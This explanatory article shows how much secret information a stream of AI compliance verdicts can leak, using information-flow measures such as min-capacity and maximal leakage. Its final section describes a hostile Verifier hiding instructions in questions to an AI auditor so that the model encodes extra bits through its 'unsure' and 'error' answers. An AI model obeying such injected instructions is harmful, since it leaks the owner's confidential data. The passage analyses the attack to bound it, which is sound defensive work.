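# How many bits a stream of AI compliance verdicts leaks, and how to limit them

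## What compliance verdicts are and what they can give away

A compliance verdict is a short answer, such as "pass", "fail" or "error", that a monitoring system releases after checking some computing against a rule. Verdicts feature in proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI). For example, two governments might agree to cap the computing power they use to train new models. Each would want evidence that the other keeps to the cap, but neither would open its own models or logs to provide it. The designers of such systems want a verdict to reveal only whether a government complied, but even a "pass" reveals a fact about secret computing, namely that it stayed under the cap. A government that collects a verdict every day for a year may piece together more. Computer scientists measure such leaks in bits and can often prove an upper limit on them.

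### Why a rival might accept a verdict

States hesitate to restrain their own AI programmes when they cannot tell whether others are doing the same. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) calls this the assurance dilemma. It cites US Vice President JD Vance, who told an interviewer he didn't know whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, partly because China might not pause.

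Nuclear treaties ease the dilemma with inspectors, who can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. Data centres are harder to inspect because the same chips can serve customers one day and train a forbidden model the next. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out that computations leave no physical traces. To find out what the chips had done, an inspector would have to look at the software, the data or the logs, which are what the owner wants to protect. Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report, and regard it as the central political challenge for some of the agreements they study.

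Software offers a way around this problem. Human inspectors notice and remember things they were not sent to look for, but a program can discard everything except its result, and both governments can read all of its code before it runs. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) bases much of its case for automated checks on this difference. Arms controllers had a similar idea for nuclear warheads, using devices they called information barriers.

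These plans still use human inspectors. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, and only four include verification built into the chips. In the more automated designs, people guard the building and check the wiring but don't need to read what the computers are working on.

In the literature, the party being checked is the Prover and the party that demands the evidence is the Verifier. Under a mutual agreement, each state plays both roles. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, makes worst-case assumptions about both. It treats each as a government colluding with all its domestic companies, and assumes that the Prover wants to break the rules unnoticed and the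 Verifier wants to steal the Prover's models, code and training data. A limit on leakage protects an honest Prover from a prying Verifier but does not help catch a Prover who cheats.

### One check, from capture to verdict

Cankaya's draft follows a single request to an AI model through the system. While the data centre runs, devices on its network cables copy the traffic and compute hashes of it. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. Anyone who later sees the data can check whether it matches the fingerprint, but nobody can reconstruct the data from the fingerprint. The Verifier receives only the hashes, while the Prover keeps the traffic and can't alter it afterwards without breaking the match.

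Later, the Verifier picks a random sample of hashes and challenges the Prover to back them up. A sample is enough because even rare cheating is likely to show up in it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) calculates that 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of exposing a Prover who misreports one record in a thousand.

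The Prover loads the matching data into a sealed environment inside its own facility. This environment is a set of computers cut off from the outside world except for a few links that both sides watch. Each side has its own computer there because neither trusts a machine the other has built. Both computers check that the data match the hashes, then repeat the original computation to see whether it gives the recorded output. They then test the reconstructed work against the rules, such as whether it was training or ordinary use and whether the model was on the approved list.

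The two computers then compare their conclusions. If they agree, a short result goes to both parties over a link that strips out hidden signals. If the computers found no problem in the gigabytes of confidential traffic they checked, the result only needs to list the hashes that the Verifier challenged, which is equivalent to "pass".

An alternative family of designs moves the check onto the chips. *Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEGs, would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) argues that rival states may never find an organisation they would all trust with a detailed view of their AI programmes, so the hardware should do the checking locally. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how the processors could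 pool their records and certify that a training run used fewer than an agreed number of operations, without revealing the exact number.

### What exists in late 2026

As of early December 2026, public reporting shows no AI agreement in force that uses hardware verdicts. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have made some diplomatic progress on AI, but they are still a long way from an agreement that monitors chips. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported in September on a new dialogue about AI's risks and benefits. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, wrote in late November that the two presidents had agreed AI should not launch major military strikes on its own, and that neither side had explained how this would work.

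Most of the designs have not been built. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of verification. Three are technical (security features in the chips, taps on the network, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use) and three depend on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies). Only the technical layers could produce verdicts, and the authors expect that a determined state could get around them until research has advanced a good deal. Using a different approach, Harack and colleagues reach the compatible judgement that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort.

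Timing is also a problem for FlexHEGs. Petrie and Aarne wanted them ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, but they roughly estimate that chips with the guarantees built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones at the frontier, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. If a manufacturer had started when they wrote, in April 2025, its chips would displace older ones around the beginning of 2029 at the earliest. They therefore also consider parts that engineers could retrofit to existing chips. A cap on training compute needs an on-chip meter for counting operations, or an equivalent, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists such meters among the mechanisms that still need research and development.

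Some pieces have reached the laboratory bench:

- The engineering firm behind Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* tested whether an ordinary server could hash everything on a link that carries 400 gigabits a second. It kept up when the traffic came in packets of 1,500 bytes or more, and fell behind on the smallest packets.
- Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, built a monitor that tells training from ordinary use by the volume of traffic between machines. In one comparison, training averaged about a gigabyte a second and ordinary use about ten kilobytes. They ran it on two machines with four AI chips between them, and their Verifier reads dashboards or reports, which contain far more than a verdict.
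- The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose for hashing all of a data centre's traffic is still a design. They put the cost of a demonstration device at roughly a small team of engineers for a few months.

Chipmakers already sell trusted execution environments, protected regions of a chip that hide data even from the machine's operator and sign a statement of which software they have loaded. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) describes products from Apple, Google and WhatsApp that rely on them, and thinks the biggest obstacle to using them in governance is that the hardware is hard to audit. Harack thinks the technology is good enough for commercial AI, and points to a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic ran mutually inspected code on one another's private data. But Harack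 would not count on the technology against a determined effort by the United States or China.

### The secrets at stake, by size

How much a verdict endangers a secret depends first on the secret's size, measured in bits. One bit is the information that halves a set of equally likely possibilities. Suppose someone has picked a number from 1 to 1,024. Learning whether it is above 512 leaves 512 candidates, another such question leaves 256, and ten questions leave only one, so the secret contains ten bits. In general, *n* bits single out one possibility among 2<sup>*n*</sup>.

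The Prover's secrets differ enormously on this scale. The figures below are illustrations, and all except those for the weights rest on the assumption that every possibility is equally likely.

| Secret | Example | Size in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 671 billion numbers, stored at 16 bits each | about 10.7 trillion |
| A year of daily cluster load | 365 days, each at one of 1,024 levels | 3,650 |
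| Cluster load on one day | one of 1,024 levels | 10 |
| Training schedule | the day of the year on which one large run begins | about 8.5 |
| Fleet size | the number of chips, sorted into 16 size classes | 4 |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The table uses DeepSeek-R1 as its example, with the parameter count given by Sarbakysh and Moskvin. Leaking its weights through verdicts at one bit a day would take about 29 billion years, so someone trying to steal them will look for a faster route.

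Small secrets could leak much sooner. At one bit a day, a stream of verdicts could reveal the fleet size in the table in less than a week. A government that knows roughly how many chips its rival runs, and in which week they all became busy, can make a fair guess at when the next big model will arrive. Verdicts could also reveal small facts about large secrets, such as whether a model exceeds a certain size, without exposing the model's weights.

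### A data centre with 1,024 levels

In a hypothetical case, a data centre's training compute falls each day into one of 1,024 levels, from almost idle (level 1) to full capacity (level 1,024). An agreement permits level 1,000 and below. The Verifier receives one verdict a day for 365 days and should learn nothing else about the load.

Real rules would probably be more complicated. Cankaya doubts that checking totals, such as training compute, is enough to stop covert development, and wants checks on individual pieces of work. Those checks would still produce short outputs, and the same counting method applies to them.

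The method needs two ingredients. One is the *channel*, a table that gives the probability of each observable output for each possible value of the secret. For the data centre it has 1,024 rows, one per level, but they come in only two kinds:

| Compute level that day | Probability of "pass" | Probability of "fail" |
|---|---|---|
| Each level from 1 to 1,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Each level from 1,001 to 1,024 | 0 | 1 |

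Every row adds up to 1, since some output always appears. This device makes no errors, so its table contains only ones and zeros. If it broke down on one day in a hundred, regardless of load, the table would need a third column for "error", with 0.01 in every row, and each 1 would become 0.99. The columns have to cover everything the Verifier can observe. If verdicts came later on busy days, a table that left out arrival times would understate the leak.

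The other ingredient is the *prior*, the probabilities the Verifier gives the possible secrets before seeing any verdict. A Verifier who knows nothing about the data centre might give each level the same probability, 1 in 1,024, and would then expect a "pass" on about 97.7% of days. Real Verifiers know more, and an intelligence agency would start with at least the information that Koopmanschap and Barten describe. They judge that satellites can reliably spot facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 high-end AI chips. They also cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them.

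The same verdict can be nearly useless to one reader and decisive for another, depending on their priors. A Verifier who began with equal odds on every level only rules out the 24 highest levels after a "pass". But if a source inside the company has already helped the Verifier narrow the load down to level 990 or level 1,010, the Verifier learns which one it is from a single verdict. The device and its channel table are the same in both cases. The Prover can inspect the table but cannot see the Verifier's prior, so it has good reason to want a limit that holds for any prior.

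Channels and priors, as used here, come from quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security that studies how much a program's visible output reveals about its secret input. For instance, when a login page rejects an attacker's guess, the attacker has ruled out one password. Few writers on AI agreements have used this mathematics. They mostly treat confidentiality as a property that a good design should have, and seldom add up how much information leaks. Cankaya comes closer than most. He estimates that a Verifier can gain one bit each time it deliberately triggers a fault, and proposes that the two sides agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate.

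## Measuring what one verdict reveals

Cankaya's figure of one bit per fault matches the common intuition that a yes-or-no answer carries one bit. For the data centre with 1,024 levels, one bit is the right figure for some purposes, but 0.16 bits is also defensible, and on a day when the device reports "fail", the Verifier learns about 5.4 bits. All three figures come from the same channel table and the same prior, which gives every level equal odds. They differ because they measure different things, so a treaty that set a limit "in bits" would have to specify which measure it used.

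### How much uncertainty a verdict removes

Information theorists usually start from entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty. If a secret *X* takes the value *x* with probability *p*(*x*), its entropy is

*H*(*X*) = −Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *p*(*x*) log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*x*)

For equally likely values this is just the secret's size in bits, so the 1,024 levels have an entropy of 10 bits. Mutual information is the average drop in entropy once the output *Y* arrives:

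*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*)

Here *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the entropy that remains, averaged over the outputs. A "pass" leaves 1,000 equally likely levels, or 9.966 bits. A "fail" leaves 24, or 4.585 bits. The Verifier expects a "pass" with probability 1,000/1,024 and a "fail" with probability 24/1,024, so

*H*(*X* | *Y*) = 0.9766 × 9.966 + 0.0234 × 4.585 ≈ 9.840 bits

and the mutual information is 10 − 9.840 = 0.160 bits.

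*Quantitative Information Leakage*, a set of lecture slides, links entropy to a guessing game in which an adversary tries to find a secret in as few questions as possible by asking whether it lies in any chosen set. In this game, the Verifier needs ten questions to find the level before seeing the verdict and about 9.84 on average afterward. The reduction is small because the verdict is nearly always "pass", which the Verifier already expected.

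Shannon capacity is the largest mutual information that any prior can produce:

*C* = max over all priors of *I*(*X*; *Y*)

When a device makes no random errors, the mutual information equals the entropy of the verdict, which is at most 1 bit for two possible outputs. It reaches 1 bit when the Verifier thinks "pass" and "fail" are equally likely, for example if a source has narrowed the load to either level 990 or level 1,010. A Prover who counts on leaking only 0.16 bits is assuming that the Verifier initially knows nothing about the load.

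### The chance of a correct guess

In 2009 Geoffrey Smith, a computer scientist at Florida International University, argued that mutual information is a poor guide to security even when the prior is right. Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025), a set of course slides, reproduces the core of his argument. Smith compared two programs that handle a secret number of 8*k* bits, with all values equally likely. For *k* = 10 the secret has 80 bits, and the programs work like this:

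- The all-or-nothing program prints the whole number if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise prints 1.
- The last-digits program always prints the last 11 bits and nothing else.

| | All-or-nothing program | Last-digits program |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 10.17 bits | 11 bits |
| Chance of guessing the secret in one try | 1 in 8 | 1 in 2<sup>69</sup> |
| Min-entropy leakage | about 77 bits | 11 bits |

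The last-digits program keeps its secret safe in practice, because an attacker still has 2<sup>69</sup> (about 590 billion billion) possible values to guess among. The all-or-nothing program gives away its whole secret one time in eight, even though it leaks slightly less as measured by mutual information.

Other researchers had hoped to use the remaining entropy as a security guarantee. It sets a lower limit on how many guesses an attacker needs on average, but that average can be enormous even when the first guess has a good chance of being right. Fano's inequality limits how likely the first guess is to be right, but Smith found this limit very weak. For a program that reveals 5 bits of a 32-bit number, the inequality guarantees only that the first guess fails at least 81% of the time, while the true figure is above 99.999999%.

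Smith proposed measuring the chance of a correct guess directly. He called it the *vulnerability* of the secret. Before any output, an attacker's best guess is the most probable value, so

*V*(*X*) = max<sub>*x*</sub> *p*(*x*)

After the output, the attacker guesses again with better information. If *C*(*x*, *y*) is the channel table's entry for secret *x* and output *y*, the average chance of success becomes

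*V*(*X* | *Y*) = Σ<sub>*y*</sub> max<sub>*x*</sub> *p*(*x*) *C*(*x*, *y*)

Min-entropy leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio:

*L* = log<sub>2</sub> ( *V*(*X* | *Y*) / *V*(*X*) )

In the data centre, the Verifier starts with a 1 in 1,024 chance of naming the right level. That becomes 1 in 1,000 after a "pass" and 1 in 24 after a "fail". Weighted by how often each verdict comes up,

*V*(*X* | *Y*) = (1,000/1,024) × (1/1,000) + (24/1,024) × (1/24) = 2/1,024

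The chance has doubled, so the leakage is 1 bit. A cap at level 500 or level 1,023 would also give 1 bit, because the calculation doesn't depend on the cap's position. Smith proved the general result that if the device makes no random errors and all secrets are equally likely, the leakage is the logarithm of the number of different possible outputs.

Min-capacity is the largest min-entropy leakage that any prior can produce, and it has a simple formula:

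*ML* = log<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>*y*</sub> max<sub>*x*</sub> *C*(*x*, *y*)

The min-capacity is the logarithm of the sum of the largest entries in each column of the channel table. *Quantitative Information Leakage* gives a short proof that leakage always reaches this maximum when all secrets are equally likely. The "pass" and "fail" columns each have a largest entry of 1, so the min-capacity of one verdict is log<sub>2</sub> 2 = 1 bit. For the device that breaks down on one day in a hundred, the largest entries are 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01, and the min-capacity falls slightly, to log<sub>2</sub> 1.99 ≈ 0.993 bits, because an "error" unrelated to the load reveals nothing about it.

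### Verifiers with other aims

A rival government would seldom care about the exact level. It might be happy with a rough figure, or want to know only whether the data centre was busy. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, extended Smith's measure to cover such aims. A *gain function* *g*(*w*, *x*) gives the value, between 0 and 1, of making guess *w* when the secret is *x*. Before the verdict, the Verifier's best expected score is

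*V*<sub>*g*</sub>(*X*) = max<sub>*w*</sub> Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *p*(*x*) *g*(*w*, *x*)

After the verdict, the Verifier picks the best guess for the output it has seen, and the average score over outputs takes the place of *V*(*X* | *Y*). The leakage is again the logarithm of the ratio. If only an exact guess scores, this is min-entropy leakage. For one verdict, with equal odds on every level, some other aims work out as follows:

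| The Verifier wants to | Score before | Score after | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| name the exact level | 1/1,024 | 2/1,024 | 1 bit |
| name it within three tries | 3/1,024 | 6/1,024 | 1 bit |
| come within 10 levels | 21/1,024 | 42/1,024 | 1 bit |
| come within 100 levels | 201/1,024 | 225/1,024 | 0.16 bits |
| say whether the load was above level 512 | 512/1,024 | 536/1,024 | 0.07 bits |
| say whether the load was above the cap | 1,000/1,024 | 1,024/1,024 | 0.03 bits |

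A Verifier who always guessed "below the cap" would already have been right 97.7% of the time. This explains the last row, which looks odd because the verdict is about the cap itself.

None of these figures exceeds 1 bit, and no other aim would give one that does. Alvim and colleagues proved that min-capacity is an upper limit on the leakage for every gain function and every prior, a result that later papers call the Miracle Theorem. With two verdicts, a coin toss is enough to explain it. A Verifier without the verdict can toss a fair coin, treat heads as "pass" and tails as "fail", and make the guess it would have made on that verdict. The coin agrees with the device half the time, so the Verifier gets at least half the score that the real verdict would have brought. The real verdict can therefore at most double the score, which corresponds to 1 bit. For other channel tables, the same argument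 uses a weighted die that shows each output with a probability proportional to the largest entry in its column. The maximum factor is then the sum of those entries, which is the number inside the logarithm in the min-capacity formula.

The theorem comes with conditions, and a treaty could easily violate some of them:

- **Scores can't be negative.** The coin-tossing Verifier must lose nothing when the coin is wrong. Suppose instead that a correct accusation of cheating earns 1 point, a false one costs 1 point and silence earns 0. Before the verdict the Verifier's best choice is silence, with a score of zero. After it, accusing on every "fail" earns 24/1,024 on average. The ratio is infinite, so the theorem can't cover this case.
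- **The limit applies to an average over outputs.** A single output can reveal more.
- **The table must be complete.** The theorem also assumes finite lists of secrets, outputs and guesses.

A Prover can safely assume a leakage below the min-capacity only if it knows what the Verifier is after. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) showed that for any prior that gives every secret a nonzero probability, there is a gain function whose leakage equals the min-capacity. This function gives more weight to correct guesses about unlikely secrets. The paper's example is a cancer test that flags 90% of patients with cancer and 7% of those without, in a population where 1 in 125 has the disease. "No cancer" remains the best single guess whatever the result, so the min-entropy leakage is zero. But if spotting a cancer is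 worth 124 times as much as correctly ruling one out, the leakage is 0.87 bits, which is the test's min-capacity. Similarly, in the last row of the table above, a Verifier who cares far more about catching a breach than about confirming compliance can get the full bit from a verdict.

Alvim and colleagues also point out that a ratio can mislead. Their example is a database of 1,000 users' passwords, each of 10 bits, and a leak that reveals one randomly chosen user's password. For an attacker who wants the whole database, the chance of success rises from 2<sup>−10,000</sup> to 2<sup>−9,990</sup>, which is still hopeless. For an attacker who wants any one password, it rises from about one in a thousand to certainty. Both leaks measure 10 bits. They therefore also study *additive leakage*, the difference between the scores before and after the leak, which also works for negative scores. One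 verdict leaks a bit when measured as a ratio, but it raises the Verifier's chance of naming the exact level by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the level remains hard to guess.

### The same number from information theory

*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) derives nearly the same formula as min-capacity from a different starting point. It considers an attacker who wants to guess some quantity that depends on the secret, perhaps with some randomness, when the system's designer doesn't know which quantity. The paper defines *maximal leakage* as the logarithm of the largest factor by which the output can raise the chance of guessing any such quantity correctly. This equals the logarithm of the sum of the columns' largest entries, ignoring any secret that the prior rules out. Maximal leakage therefore equals min-capacity if the Verifier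 gives every level a nonzero probability, but it is zero if the Verifier is already certain that the load never exceeds level 1,000.

The number stays the same if the attacker chooses its target after seeing the output, makes several guesses, or needs only an approximate guess. This matters because a Prover can't know what a foreign intelligence service will find useful next year.

Issa and colleagues also showed why Shannon capacity is not a safe substitute for min-capacity. Min-capacity is never below Shannon capacity, and the two are equal when the device makes no random errors. But a device whose verdict is right 51% of the time, whether or not the Prover complies, has a Shannon capacity of about 0.0003 bits and a min-capacity of about 0.029 bits, roughly a hundred times as much. The ratio grows without limit as the accuracy approaches 50%, so no safety factor applied to Shannon capacity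 would always be large enough. Shannon capacity measures how much information a receiver can reconstruct reliably, but a spy benefits even from slightly better odds of guessing correctly.

### What a "fail" reveals

Smith's measure is also an average, so it can hide rare outputs. He noted that a program that always prints all but the last three bits of an 80-bit secret has almost exactly the same min-entropy leakage as the all-or-nothing program, about 77 bits. But the first program always leaves eight candidates for the secret, while the all-or-nothing program leaves either one candidate or nearly all possible values.

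Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, measure each output separately. The leakage of an output *y* is

*ℓ*(*y*) = log<sub>2</sub> max<sub>*x*</sub> ( *p*(*x* | *y*) / *p*(*x*) )

This is the largest factor by which the output makes any value of the secret more likely, expressed in bits. It also limits the gain from that output for every non-negative gain function, so it is a cautious measure of realised leakage. For a device without random errors it simplifies to −log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*y*), which means that surprising outputs leak the most:

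- "Pass" has probability 1,000/1,024 and leaks 0.034 bits.
- "Fail" has probability 24/1,024 and leaks log<sub>2</sub> (1,024/24) ≈ 5.4 bits. Each of the 24 levels above the cap has become about 43 times as likely.

For the data centre, the mean of 0.034 and 5.4 bits, weighted by how often each verdict occurs, is the mutual information, 0.16 bits. The mean of the corresponding factors (1.024 and 42.67), with the same weights, is 2, and its base-2 logarithm gives the min-capacity of 1 bit.

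Researchers disagree about how much rare outputs should count. Issa and colleagues assume the designer will tolerate a revealing output if it is improbable enough. Saeidian and colleagues think this assumption may be too lax where privacy is critical, as in healthcare. *Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy* (2026) also warns that averages can severely underestimate the risk.

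For compliance verdicts, the 5.4 bits are less alarming than they look. With an error-free device, only a Prover that breaks the cap can trigger a "fail", and that Prover has little ground to object to being exposed. An unexpected "pass" is more of a problem. If the Verifier was 99% sure that the Prover was cheating, a "pass" leaks log<sub>2</sub> 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, and the honest Prover cannot prevent this, although it may welcome being cleared.

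Negotiators might therefore want to cap realised leakage as well as the average, but there are two problems. The first is that realised leakage depends on the prior as well as the channel table. It can't exceed 10 bits when 1,024 levels are equally likely, but no limit holds for all priors. Saeidian and colleagues reply that priors are often public or easy to estimate, as with population maps for location data, but a rival's intelligence estimate of a data centre is neither.

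The other problem is enforcement. A device that withheld every verdict above some leakage limit would stay silent exactly when the answer was "fail", and the Verifier would soon learn that silence meant failure. A weaker guarantee, that leakage stays low except with some small probability, can break when outputs are merged. Saeidian and colleagues construct a case with four outputs in which leakage is 0.26 bits five times out of six. After someone merges the outputs into two groups, leakage is 0.42 bits every time, so the original guarantee no longer holds even though merging adds no information. They propose a stricter guarantee that still holds after such merging.

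### Inspectors who start out wrong

Mutual information and min-entropy leakage both assume that the Verifier's prior is correct, meaning that the secret takes each value as often as the Verifier expects. This assumption doesn't hold for nuclear inspectors. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (Macdonald and Kemp, 2018) points out that if an inspector already had the right prior for a country's warheads, the country would have no private information to protect. The paper adds that falling entropy shows only that the inspector has become more certain, which can happen while the inspector settles on a wrong answer.

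So they measure accuracy instead. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between true probabilities *p* and believed probabilities *q*,

*D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *p*(*x*) log<sub>2</sub> ( *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*) ),

is zero when the beliefs are exactly right and grows as they get worse. An inspector's *learning* is the divergence before a measurement minus the divergence after it. Averaged over warheads and readings, it splits into two parts:

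Learning = *I*(*X*; *Y*) + *D*( true probabilities of the readings ‖ probabilities the inspector expected )

The "natural" part is the mutual information. The weapon's owner, who knows the true probabilities, can calculate it without assuming anything about the inspector's beliefs. The "corrective" part depends on how wrong those beliefs were. The corrective part is never negative, so on average the inspector learns at least as much as the natural part.

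An upper limit doesn't exist, and the data centre shows why. Suppose the Prover in fact breaks the cap on half of all days, while the Verifier, with equal odds on every level, expects this on only 2.3% of them. The natural part is 1 bit. The corrective part is

0.5 × log<sub>2</sub> (0.5/0.9766) + 0.5 × log<sub>2</sub> (0.5/0.0234) ≈ 1.7 bits

The total of 2.7 bits from one verdict is already well above the min-capacity. If the Verifier had put the chance of a breach at one in a million, it would learn about 10 bits on average. If it had put the chance at zero, the formula would give infinity.

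A Verifier who learns more from a verdict doesn't necessarily end up better informed, though. Suppose the load is at level 1,010 and the verdict is "fail". A Verifier who began with equal odds starts 10 bits short of knowing the level, learns 5.4 and ends 4.6 bits short. A Verifier who gave the levels above the cap a total chance of one in a million, spread evenly among them, starts 24.5 bits short and learns 19.9, but also ends 4.6 bits short, with the same 24 candidate levels. Macdonald and Kemp make the general point that an owner can't find out how much an inspector could end up knowing by assuming the prior that the verdict would correct most.

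They tested their measure on 10,000 simulated warheads. Each had one secret property, with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 7 across the warheads. The inspector started with equal odds on every value within a range, took up to 100 noisy readings of each warhead, and made a best estimate after each reading. Averaged over all the warheads, the new measure and the drop in entropy tracked the error of the estimates about equally well. In individual cases, the new measure had a correlation of 0.88 with the error, compared with only 0.45 for the drop in entropy.

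In a second simulation, a secret random number shifted every reading, and the inspector knew only how such shifts were distributed. The inspector's estimates settled on values that were, on average, 9.5 away from the mean. The entropy measure kept rising even though these estimates were wrong, while the new measure fell in almost every case. This difference is not very surprising, because only the new measure uses the true answer, but the simulations show that an inspector's growing confidence is poor evidence of a leak.

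Macdonald and Kemp wrote that they could not find their measure in the literature, but computer scientists had already published a similar one. In *Belief in Information Flow* (2005), Clarkson, Myers and Schneider objected to uncertainty-based measures on the same grounds and instead measured the improvement in an attacker's accuracy, also with Kullback–Leibler divergence. In *Quantifying Leakage in the Presence of Unreliable Sources of Information* (2016), Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone repeat Smith's objection that when the attacker's beliefs happen to be right, this measure reduces to mutual information and again mismeasures Smith's two programs. They prefer to calculate how often an attacker would be correct by guessing what they believe is most likely.

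A verdict with a min-capacity of 1 bit can teach a Verifier 2.7 bits, or 20, because the two numbers have different starting points. Macdonald and Kemp measure the Verifier's progress from its prior beliefs, however wrong they were. Min-capacity compares the Verifier with one that tosses a coin and acts on the result as if it were the verdict. Whatever the true level is, the coin agrees with the device half the time, so even a badly mistaken Verifier does at most twice as well with the verdict as it could have done with the coin.

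Min-capacity is the more useful measure for a Prover worried about what its rival will be able to guess, and the Prover can compute it without knowing what the rival believes. It is much less reassuring for a Prover whose security depends on the rival being wrong. If a government has convinced its rival that the government's data centre is idle, one verdict can undo the deception, even though the min-capacity of that verdict is still only 1 bit.

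## Adding up the bits over a year of verdicts

A single pass-or-fail verdict has a min-capacity of 1 bit, and a year of daily verdicts has a min-capacity of at most 365 bits. Proving this takes little more than counting the verdicts and the forms each can take.

### Counting histories

A *history* is everything the Verifier receives over the whole period. For the data centre with 1,024 levels, it might be 200 passes, one fail and 164 more passes. The year as a whole has its own channel table, with a row for every possible sequence of daily loads and a column for every history that the Verifier could tell apart from the others. Each column's largest entry is a probability and can't exceed 1, so the sum inside the min-capacity formula can't exceed the number of columns:

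*ML* ≤ log<sub>2</sub> (number of distinguishable histories)

If there are *n* verdicts and each takes one of *k* forms, there are at most *k*<sup>*n*</sup> histories, which gives

*ML* ≤ *n* log<sub>2</sub> *k*

A year of 365 "pass" or "fail" verdicts can leak at most 365 bits, a tenth of the 3,650 bits in the year's loads. If the device can also report "error", the limit rises to 365 × log<sub>2</sub> 3 ≈ 579 bits. Arrival times and missing verdicts can also distinguish one history from another, so a count that leaves them out is too low.

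For an error-free device the limit is exact, provided the load can cross the cap on any day, because all 2<sup>365</sup> histories can then occur. The limit is loose for the device that breaks down at random on one day in a hundred, which has a min-capacity of 0.993 bits a day, or about 362 bits a year, well below 579. But the lower figure holds only if the breakdowns are random. If someone has tampered with the device so that it breaks down on busy days, the channel table and the figure of 362 bits are both wrong. The limit of 579 bits still holds, because the device can send only three different messages.

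### Questions that depend on earlier answers

The data centre's device answers the same question every day. In other designs the Verifier chooses each question and can base it on earlier answers, which looks more dangerous. Suppose the Verifier could ask whether a given day's load was above a threshold of its choice. It could find the exact level in ten questions by halving the range each time. If it had to submit all its questions in advance, it would need to include all 1,023 possible thresholds to be sure of finding the level.

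The counting bound already allows for questions that depend on earlier answers. A Verifier's strategy is a rule that picks the next question from the answers so far. Under a given strategy, the answers determine the questions, so the questions create no extra histories. Ten yes-or-no answers produce at most 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 histories and leak at most 10 bits, whatever the strategy. Repeated halving is efficient because it uses all 1,024 histories, while most of the answers to the list of 1,023 thresholds are redundant.

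Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, proved that the min-capacity of a system without random errors is the logarithm of the largest number of histories that a single strategy can produce. A Verifier gains nothing by choosing questions at random, because at least one of the fixed strategies it randomizes over leaks as much as the random mixture does.

In *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries*, Boreale and Pampaloni (2015) found that when a device keeps no memory between questions, a Verifier who plans every question in advance can eventually learn as much as one who adapts. Adapting reduces the number of questions needed, by at most a factor equal to the number of different questions available. In the threshold example, 1,023 questions are available and adapting reduces the number needed by a factor of about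 102. An agreement that banned adaptive questions but didn't limit the number of questions would therefore only slow the Verifier down.

### An AI auditor with four answers

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) uses the counting bound to limit what an AI auditor can leak. The auditor is a language model that runs in a trusted execution environment and can read the Prover's private files, such as a company's source code. The Verifier sends it questions one at a time. The auditor searches the files, reasons about them and replies with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", and a simple filter blocks anything else. The Prover sets a maximum number of questions per session, and the auditor's code enforces this limit. With four possible answers, each reply leaks at most 2 bits, so a session of 40 questions leaks at most 80 bits.

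The 80-bit limit holds however the model behaves. A hostile Verifier could ask whether the first bit of a secret key is 1, then the second, and so on. It could also hide instructions in its questions that make the model use "unsure" and "error" as a code for extra bits. Either way, it gets at most 80 bits, so its chance of guessing a random 256-bit key rises from 2<sup>−256</sup> to at most 2<sup>−176</sup>, which is still negligible.

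Statisticians use the same reasoning to keep analysts who reuse a dataset from drawing false conclusions. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proves that if a bad outcome has probability at most *β* for each fixed string of earlier answers, its probability is at most *Nβ* when the analyst may see any of *N* strings. For the Prover, the bad outcome is a correct guess.

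Rowstron's bound leaves out several things:

- **Further sessions.** Four sessions on the same files could leak 320 bits, enough for the whole key. Small secrets, such as a 4-bit fleet size, fit easily into one session.
- **The rest of the reply.** With each answer the Verifier receives a signed certificate that depends on a hash of what the auditor has read. At the end it also receives an encrypted log of the auditor's reasoning. These are much longer than 80 bits, and they stay harmless only as long as nobody breaks the cryptography. The log's length may also show roughly how much the auditor wrote.
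- **Response times.** Rowstron suggests making every answer take equally long, but did not implement this.
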